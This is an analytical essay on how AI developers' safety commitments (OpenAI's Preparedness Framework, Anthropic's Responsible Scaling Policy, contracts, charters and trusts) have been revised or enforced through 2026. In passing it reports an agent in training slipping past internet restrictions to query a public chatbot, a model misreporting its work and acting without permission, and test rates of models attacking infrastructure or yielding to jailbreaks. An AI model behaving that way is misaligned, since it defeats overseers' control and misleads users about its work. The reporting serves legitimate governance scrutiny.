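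An early case is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The promise was meant to cover four years, and OpenAI set up a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune magazine reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received anything near the promised share.

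OpenAI made the promise when it wanted to attract researchers to the team, but had to provide the chips later, when its products needed them too. It could easily have foreseen this conflict. The promise even became easier to keep over time, because the share referred to the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its capacity tripled every year, the promised amount would be only about 2 percent of the total after two years. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI never explained how it would count the capacity it provided, so it is hard to say exactly when or by how much it fell short.

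### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. When the company revised the policy in 2024, it said it was keeping "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

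Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations, and only if the model is "highly capable", meaning it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
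- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

These promises don't cover a close race with at least one careless rival. Anthropic could proceed in such a race because it would not be clearly ahead and not all of its competitors would be safe. Many people would say a pause matters most in that situation.

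Anthropic's reason is the usual argument against holding back alone, that the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates what it expects to do whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone.

The change can be defended as a response to time inconsistency. The old promise put no limit on how much Anthropic could lose by pausing, and a company might well abandon such a promise under pressure. Under the new one, Anthropic could lose its lead by delaying but shouldn't fall behind, so it is more likely to keep the promise. Anthropic had also never claimed that the policy was permanent, and in earlier versions it warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers didn't accept similar ones.

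Still, Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the collective action problem it describes was just as easy to see then. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before finding out what it would lose by keeping it. And Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead, although a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are catching up.

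In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It must publish Risk Reports that assess its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, it must publish that comparison, and the board and the trust must approve the report. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. A duty to publish is easier for outsiders to check than a duty to make a model safe, and much easier for a company to meet. But a frank Risk Report may reveal that a model is dangerous even though no one has promised to hold it back.

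In a small example from 2024, Anthropic revised a testing deadline after missing it. The company admits in its public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that hurried testing produced worse results, which is plausible. The lapse was trivial, and the company deserves credit for disclosing it.

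### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The 2023 version had tied release and further development to OpenAI's risk scores, and the company lists the exception among its main changes. OpenAI's reason for the exception, which resembles Anthropic's, is that a careless release elsewhere could raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's safeguards would do little to reduce it.

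To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released or developed such a system, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that shows this.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The conditions are stricter than a quick reading of the announcement suggests, and OpenAI could not make an adjustment quietly because it must announce any change. However, the minimum level of protection depends on the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40 percent. OpenAI could lower its figure to 41 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The only obstacle would be having to judge for itself that this added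 little to the overall risk, which becomes easier the more dangerous the rival's model is. Several companies could each conclude that their own contribution was small while the total risk grew considerably.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards above the rival's level, while Anthropic promises no such margin in a close race. But Anthropic's board and trust must approve a decision that rests on comparisons with rivals, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can make such a decision, though the board can reverse it.

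### Did the written policies cause the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the Critical threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

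The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written that standard, but it stopped only the work that didn't meet its new controls. On a more generous reading, OpenAI specified the standard when it listed those controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. The framework doesn't define a Critical standard or require OpenAI to publish it anywhere in particular, so both readings are possible.

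OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. The rewriting was under way on 18 August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Astra came out about two weeks later with no new version in place. "We expect" is not quite a promise, but readers in 2025 could reasonably have assumed that rules for Critical models would be in place before any such model existed.

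OpenAI supported its judgement with tests that it ran itself, and it also decided what results were good enough. In tests that tried to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still failed to refuse about one forbidden request in twelve, which other safeguards would have had to catch.

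The framework does seem to have changed OpenAI's conduct here. Without a published Critical threshold, the company would have had less reason to announce in August that an unreleased model might be exceptionally dangerous. It also says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. The delay was short, since the release came only 27 days after the first warning.

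**The August pause.** OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A larger training run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. The evidence about Astra triggered the framework's requirement for safeguards during the development of any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. The attack did not, because Astra had no part in it and the framework has no rule that training must stop after an escape. When safeguards fail, the framework requires OpenAI only to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

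The attack therefore better explains the two-week pause, which OpenAI itself describes as a response to the attack. The company used the time to make costly changes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Staff are expected to stop any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The 2025 framework did not require anything this specific.

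The case that OpenAI's written policy required it to act was stronger in September than a month earlier. An agent in training used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It had already declared Astra Critical, so it needed adequate safeguards while developing models at that level, and the escape suggested that it lacked them. If the paused models were Critical, the framework arguably required the pause.

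InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 1 December OpenAI presented the suspension as a choice it had made for safety. The company said the choice put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If OpenAI had thought its own rules required the suspension, it would more likely have cited them. Public pressure may also have contributed, since Altman had endorsed slower development only days before the escape.

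At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from those in the pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two problems in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

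OpenAI's framework may not have forbidden the release. It requires evidence that a dangerous model won't cause severe harm on its own initiative, and deception would weaken one of the arguments OpenAI could offer. But the company may rely on other arguments, such as close monitoring, and misreporting work to users is far less serious than killing thousands of people. In a statement relayed by Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain cited a very high standard for models that go to users, rather than the framework. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

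OpenAI's commercial interests explain this case fairly well. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and it hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions, so it gave up little by skipping one release. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. These commercial reasons don't make the safety concern less genuine, but they mean the episode can't show what OpenAI would do if a model were dangerous and customers wanted it badly.

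Anthropic postponed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Nothing suggests that the Responsible Scaling Policy required the delay. Anthropic has not announced that either of the policy's two conditions for delay applied, and the second would need strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model was safe, which hardly anyone believed in the autumn of 2026. Version 3.1 of the policy had stated that the company could pause even when not required to. The most likely explanation is Amodei's campaign for slower development, because it would have been hard for him to ask others to hold back while Anthropic trained at full speed.

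### Where the texts stand in December 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, appears to be the latest. It is the eighth revision in less than three years and the fifth of 2026, and it still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The smaller revisions have had mixed effects on management's discretion. Version 3.2 limited it by letting the trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

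OpenAI appears not to have replaced its framework of April 2025, although it announced in August that it would. It has described stricter practices elsewhere. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says that a framework to codify this is in progress. By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model needed a safety review before each new stage of development. These rules may well be better than the old ones, but OpenAI has set them out in posts on its website, which have no rule for how they can be revised.

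InfoCom's 1 December account describes the September pause as a past event but doesn't specify when, or whether, all the training resumed.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards under which a company would have to prove its safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. They suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. With shared levels, companies could no longer use rivals' looser rules as an excuse. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

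OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, like Anthropic's compliance framework, covers legal duties and is separate from the company's voluntary policy. California's requirement that companies justify material changes therefore probably doesn't apply to every change to the voluntary policies.

### Making a policy harder to weaken

The simplest remedy is a published log of changes. Anthropic's log gives the date and main content of every version, and includes marked-up copies of several. It has none for the two big rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0, so readers have to compare the texts to see what was removed. A log makes changes harder to hide and more damaging to the company's reputation, but it takes effect only after the company has decided to make them. In the example above, it might raise the cost of rewriting from 10 million dollars to 15 million, still far below the 50 million that a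 delay would cost.

Anthropic already requires its board to approve changes to its safety policy. Board approval is a better check on a chief executive who acts in haste than on a change that benefits the whole company, because directors also worry about falling behind. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to consider more than the company's success, but the board only has to consult it on changes to the policy. A small amendment giving the trust a veto over any weakening of the policy could have a large effect.

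Outside review could address the main weakness of both policies, that the company judges its own conduct. Anthropic must already submit some Risk Reports to external reviewers, who may publish their disagreements, and it plans a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. Neither process covers changes to the policy itself. A reviewer could publish an opinion on each proposed change, stating whether it weakens a commitment and whether the company could have foreseen its reason for the change when it made the commitment. The company could ignore the opinion, so this falls short of the ratification that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, but staff and customers would have an assessment besides the company's own.

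A notice period would do the most to prevent last-minute rewrites. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic policy rules might take effect only after two years, but a shorter period would be enough for AI. With 90 days' notice, a weaker policy would have taken effect too late to shorten the two-week pause, the six-week delay or the 27 days between the first warning about Astra and its release. The company would gain nothing by weakening a rule for a model it was about to release. Stricter rules should take effect immediately, which is another reason to have an outsider decide whether a change makes a policy stricter or weaker.

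Requiring advance notice of changes would not have prevented version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, since the company dropped its promise well before it expected the promise to constrain it. Rigid rules are also a problem in a field where some of them will prove mistaken, and companies that feel they are losing a race would be tempted to use any exception for emergencies.

A company can also weaken a policy without changing its text. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whoever is right, a framework that relies on expert judgement changes when its experts change, and none of these remedies would detect that unless the reviewers also looked at staffing.

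Another weakness of these remedies is that the company can repeal them too. Anthropic could adopt a 90-day notice period in one version of its policy and delete it in the next. The notice period would bind Anthropic only if it also applied to its own repeal and were written into a law or a document that Anthropic could not change alone, such as a contract with another party.

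## Contracts, charters and ownership structures

Some developers have put commitments about their purpose or their technology into contracts, corporate charters and trusts, which are harder to change than a safety framework. How well these commitments have held depends largely on who has the right to enforce them and what that party wants.

### What a court can do about a broken contract

American law generally treats a promise as a contract when the parties agree on reasonably definite terms and each gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. A developer that announces it will test its models for dangerous abilities usually gets nothing in return from anyone in particular, so nobody can sue for breach of contract if it stops. But a hospital group that pays $5 million for a model under a deal that includes the same promise can sue if the developer stops testing.

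A hospital group may not recover much if a developer breaks a contract to test its model. Courts usually award money, and they try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. If the developer skips the tests and the model works well in the hospitals anyway, the hospital group has lost almost nothing, even if the untested model could help someone else build a weapon. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but courts refuse to enforce one that is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. In the cost condition, *S* is therefore limited to roughly what the other party loses, however great the danger to everyone else.

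When money would not adequately compensate for a breach, a court can order a party to do what it promised (specific performance) or forbid it to do something (an injunction). Judges dislike supervising complicated work over long periods, so a customer would find it easier to get an order forbidding a company to release a model before a named test than one requiring it to run a good safety programme.

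People outside a contract usually can't enforce it, even if they would benefit from it. Courts make an exception for people the parties intended to give that right, but they seldom find that the general public qualifies. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several firms had promised the federal government to train and employ residents of a poor part of Los Angeles. The firms allegedly failed to provide the jobs, and eligible residents sued. The California Supreme Court held that the residents couldn't enforce the contracts, because the government had made them for a public purpose and had not meant to let individual residents claim damages.

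The parties could avoid this result by giving a named outside body the right to sue. Even then, they can normally change or cancel the promise until that body has relied on it, sued on it or accepted it at the parties' request. Developers keep most of their contracts confidential, and members of the public can hardly rely on a contract they have never seen.

### Who can enforce a company's public purpose

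OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The directors of such a company must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of other people affected by its conduct, and the public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation (its legal charter).

Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares, individually or as a group. At OpenAI's valuation of roughly $850 billion in spring 2026, that is about $17 billion of stock. If the company lists its shares on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. A listing would therefore let a handful of employees with shares bring a case that previously only the largest investors could bring alone.

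Such a lawsuit would still be difficult to win. The law treats directors as having met the duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. If an AI company's directors read a report on a model's dangers, discussed it for an afternoon and decided that an early release would serve the public by making a useful product available, a judge who disagreed would probably have to let the decision stand. Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Stockholders have little reason to sue a company for putting their profits ahead of that benefit, and cases in which they have used this right are hard to find.

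A nonprofit's purpose has a more suitable enforcer in the state attorney general, who can sue on the public's behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

| Instrument | Who can usually go to court | Who can usually change it |
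|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties, and outsiders to whom they meant to give a right | The parties together |
| Nonprofit's certificate of incorporation | The attorney general and the directors | The directors, subject to the attorney general's oversight |
| Public benefit corporation's certificate | Stockholders with enough shares | The directors and holders of a majority of the voting stock |
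| Purpose trust (a trust that serves an aim and has no individual beneficiaries) | Those named in the trust agreement | Those named in the trust agreement |

### The Microsoft clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license to Microsoft only technology that fell short of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this clause through its later versions. In principle, the clause protected the public, since OpenAI's nonprofit would decide what to do with AGI and might choose not to sell it at all.

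OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI precise enough for a contract. Under their 2023 agreement, according to a press report that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This was easier to measure than intelligence, but it had little to do with why the public cared about AGI. A system could outperform people at most jobs and still not count as AGI because competition kept its profits low.

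OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite financial interests in whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, which press reports put at 20 percent, and under the terms that applied from October 2025 the payments would end with AGI. If OpenAI's annual revenue were $50 billion, reaching AGI would, at that rate, save it $10 billion a year at Microsoft's expense.

The October 2025 revision addressed this conflict by having an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would now cover systems built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Outsiders now controlled the definition, but it mattered less because Microsoft could use AGI, and the nonprofit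 could no longer keep AGI off the market simply by declaring that OpenAI had built it.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it remained the same (Microsoft, 2026). Under a further amendment, which Microsoft published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. AGI no longer affects the payments, but the announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods, so parts of the clause may survive in the unpublished text.

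Only OpenAI and Microsoft could have enforced the clause, and neither ever asked a court to. They came closest to a legal fight over a different term, Microsoft's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models. After OpenAI signed a large deal with Amazon in February, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute it but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The April amendment settled the matter. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusivity and in exchange no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) describes the amendment as at least the third revision since the start of 2025.

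The public may not have lost much in April, because a test based on profit was a poor safeguard and the clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early. The public lost more in October, when Microsoft gained rights to AGI itself. Two state attorneys general were examining OpenAI's corporate structure at the time and did not object to the new one, under which the nonprofit has no special right to govern AGI.

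### OpenAI's undertakings to California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it added a commercial subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, and in December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware's attorney general had authority over the nonprofit because OpenAI had incorporated there, and California's had authority because it held charitable assets there. After both intervened, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new corporation.

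The terms are in a memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. Delaware announced similar conditions the next day. The main ones are:

- On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
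- The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a reduction of its own special rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

The memorandum between OpenAI and the state has the main features of a contract. OpenAI made promises, and the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Because the harm from neglecting a safety committee couldn't be measured in money, the natural remedy for a breach would be a court order to comply. An ordinary citizen can't ask for one, because the agreement applies only to its parties.

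The mission-only rule goes well beyond Delaware's usual duty to balance interests. Directors would break it if they released a dangerous model because a delay would hurt the share price, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could say they had weighed both sides. But the rule covers only safety and security. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, regrets in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the rule doesn't extend to other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The coalition still considers the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan.

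One of OpenAI's better-known promises is not in its legal charter, the certificate of incorporation. It appears in a 2018 statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. According to Delaware's announcement, the corporation will use these principles to pursue its mission, and California's memorandum requires it to publish them. But the coalition points out that the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the corporation legally. If a rival did pull ahead, an attorney general could argue that OpenAI's mission required it to help, but would have no specific provision in the certificate to enforce.

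The foundation's control of the corporation also depends on directors who sit on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the corporation's board in 2026. The other two were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who was not on the corporation's board. OpenAI kept its promise, but most of the foundation's directors still supervise a board on which they sit.

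Money may also influence the foundation. It received about 26 percent of the corporation, then worth some $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would take the whole company from about $500 billion to roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that this financial interest could lead the foundation to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

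Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the undertakings, and the parties have announced no changes to them. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack names the foundation as a defendant, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state statutes, not the memorandum.

### Musk v. OpenAI

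Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024 to enforce its purpose, arguing that its leaders had betrayed a charity to enrich themselves. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages, remove Sam Altman and reverse the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers replied that no binding agreement had ever required it to remain purely a nonprofit, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*.

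In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed his claims without deciding whether they had merit. According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He testified that he understood the extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier because he had been close to the company in its early years. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

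Time limits make it especially hard to challenge an organisation that changes gradually. Each step may look too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the direction is obvious, the deadline for challenging the early steps may have passed. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so the state could have challenged conduct that was too old for Musk to sue over. However, the state had resolved its concerns about the restructuring by agreement seven months before the verdict.

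The case also shows who can afford to enforce a charity's purpose privately. Musk had the money and a personal connection to OpenAI, but he also owned a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a rival. A plaintiff with a selfish motive can still have a valid claim, but he might accept a settlement that serves his own company and does nothing for the public.

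### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent, has given a special class of shares to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The shares let the trust elect some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would be able to elect a growing number of directors, reaching a majority of the board within four years. The directors it has chosen include Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

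Anthropic's trust is more independent of the company's directors than OpenAI's foundation is, because its trustees supervise the board without sitting on it. But they act mostly through the directors they elect, who have the same legal duties as any other director. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust can't order its company to withhold a model.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the same purpose as the company, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Three lawyers who worked on the arrangement, John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, wrote in 2023 that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. If the trustees neglected humanity's interests in favour of the company's, it would therefore be up to the company and those stockholders to enforce the agreement.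 No lawsuit over the trust is publicly known.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard because the design is experimental and might contain mistakes. That is a fair reason, because a permanent body that nobody could overrule could do a lot of damage if it chose badly. But the safeguard lets stockholders overrule a trust that is meant to keep their financial interests in check, and they would be most tempted to use it when the trustees were preventing them from making a great deal of money.

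### Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department concerned a contract that restricted how the customer could use the product. The department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September it insisted on the right to use the model for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department refused to let a private supplier decide how it could use the model.

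In February 2026, after talks between Anthropic and the Defense Department failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. The department could have found another supplier instead. The declaration threatened a contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with other military suppliers. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

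Hegseth had acted under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about its restrictions, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond.
- In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority didn't dispute the California findings, but held that the statute turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

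The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably rehear the case.

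Neither lawsuit asked a judge to hold the department to the usage terms. Contract law would have offered little help anyway, because the federal government can end most of its contracts whenever it likes, and if it breaks one, the supplier can generally claim only money. Anthropic had a more direct way to enforce the terms, because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. But the appeals court's majority relied on this against Anthropic, because it thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the department considered authorised.

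Anthropic and the department never agreed on new terms. Anthropic kept its last two restrictions and lost the customer, so the restrictions no longer limited what the department did once it switched to other systems. If the Washington ruling stands, the department can exclude other suppliers for building such limits into a product, even if their motives are good. That would make it riskier for developers to use contracts to control what governments do with their models.

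### Do contracts bind more firmly than pledges?

Contracts are useful because a company can't escape one without the consent of the other party, who may ask for compensation. Microsoft received something in return for giving up its exclusive rights, and OpenAI can't withdraw from its memorandum with California just because a new chief executive dislikes it. A contract also continues to bind a company after its leaders change their minds or leave, since the other party can still sue years later.

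The objection is that the parties to a contract will change it whenever both gain, even if the change hurts people who have no say. In the earlier illustration, delaying a release costs a developer $50 million, while rewriting its own policy costs $10 million. Now suppose the developer has promised a customer the delay in a contract, and an early release would cost the customer $5 million. The developer will pay up to $50 million for the customer's consent, and the customer will accept anything above $5 million. If they split the difference, the price is $27.5 million.

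The contract makes getting out of the commitment almost three times as expensive as rewriting a policy, but the developer still gets out. If the early release exposes the public to an expected $200 million of harm, the developer and the customer don't account for that harm when they negotiate. The contract would reliably prevent the release only if the customer itself stood to lose more than $50 million.

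Choosing a better counterparty can partly answer this objection. An attorney general can't lawfully take a personal payment of $27.5 million to let OpenAI ignore its safety committee. But officials have aims besides safety. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the concessions he won, which include both the priority for safety and a promise to stay in California, which OpenAI had reportedly talked of leaving. A developer could also make the same promise to many parties and require all of them to consent to any change. Any one of them could then block a harmful change, but could also block a sensible one.

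### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and others, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign contracts committing them to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits to benefit humanity broadly. Extremely large profits are those that no firm could earn without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. The proposal tests the limits of contract law because the promise is generous, might not fall due for decades and would benefit people who can't negotiate for themselves.

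The paper's illustrative schedule works like income tax, with rates that rise as profits grow in relation to the output of the whole world. If world output is $100 trillion a year, the brackets are:

| Annual profit | Share of world output | Donation from this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
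| Above $10 trillion | Above 10% | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would donate nothing from the first $100 billion, $9 billion from the next $900 billion and $200 billion from the last trillion. The total is $209 billion, or about 10.5 percent of its profit. At a profit of $1 trillion, it would donate only $9 billion.

Courts can enforce a promise to pay money according to a formula much more easily than a promise to be safe. A judge can see that $209 billion is due and order payment without understanding AI. The company would need to receive something in return for its promise, which several companies could arrange by making the promise to one another. The contract should also name a charity or trust with the right to sue, and a source for the world output figure, since statisticians revise their estimates.

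The choice of that charity matters more than the wording. OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause, because its commercial arm capped investors' returns and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps and gave the nonprofit its 26 percent stake and the right to further shares. The nonprofit's board, nearly all of whose members also served the company, agreed to the exchange. The attorneys general reviewed it, and Delaware hired the financial adviser Moelis & Company to help. But OpenAI has not fully disclosed the old caps or the terms of the new share rights, so outsiders can't tell whether the nonprofit got a fair price. An independent charity would bargain harder, and its directors would break their legal duties if they gave up a valuable claim for too little.

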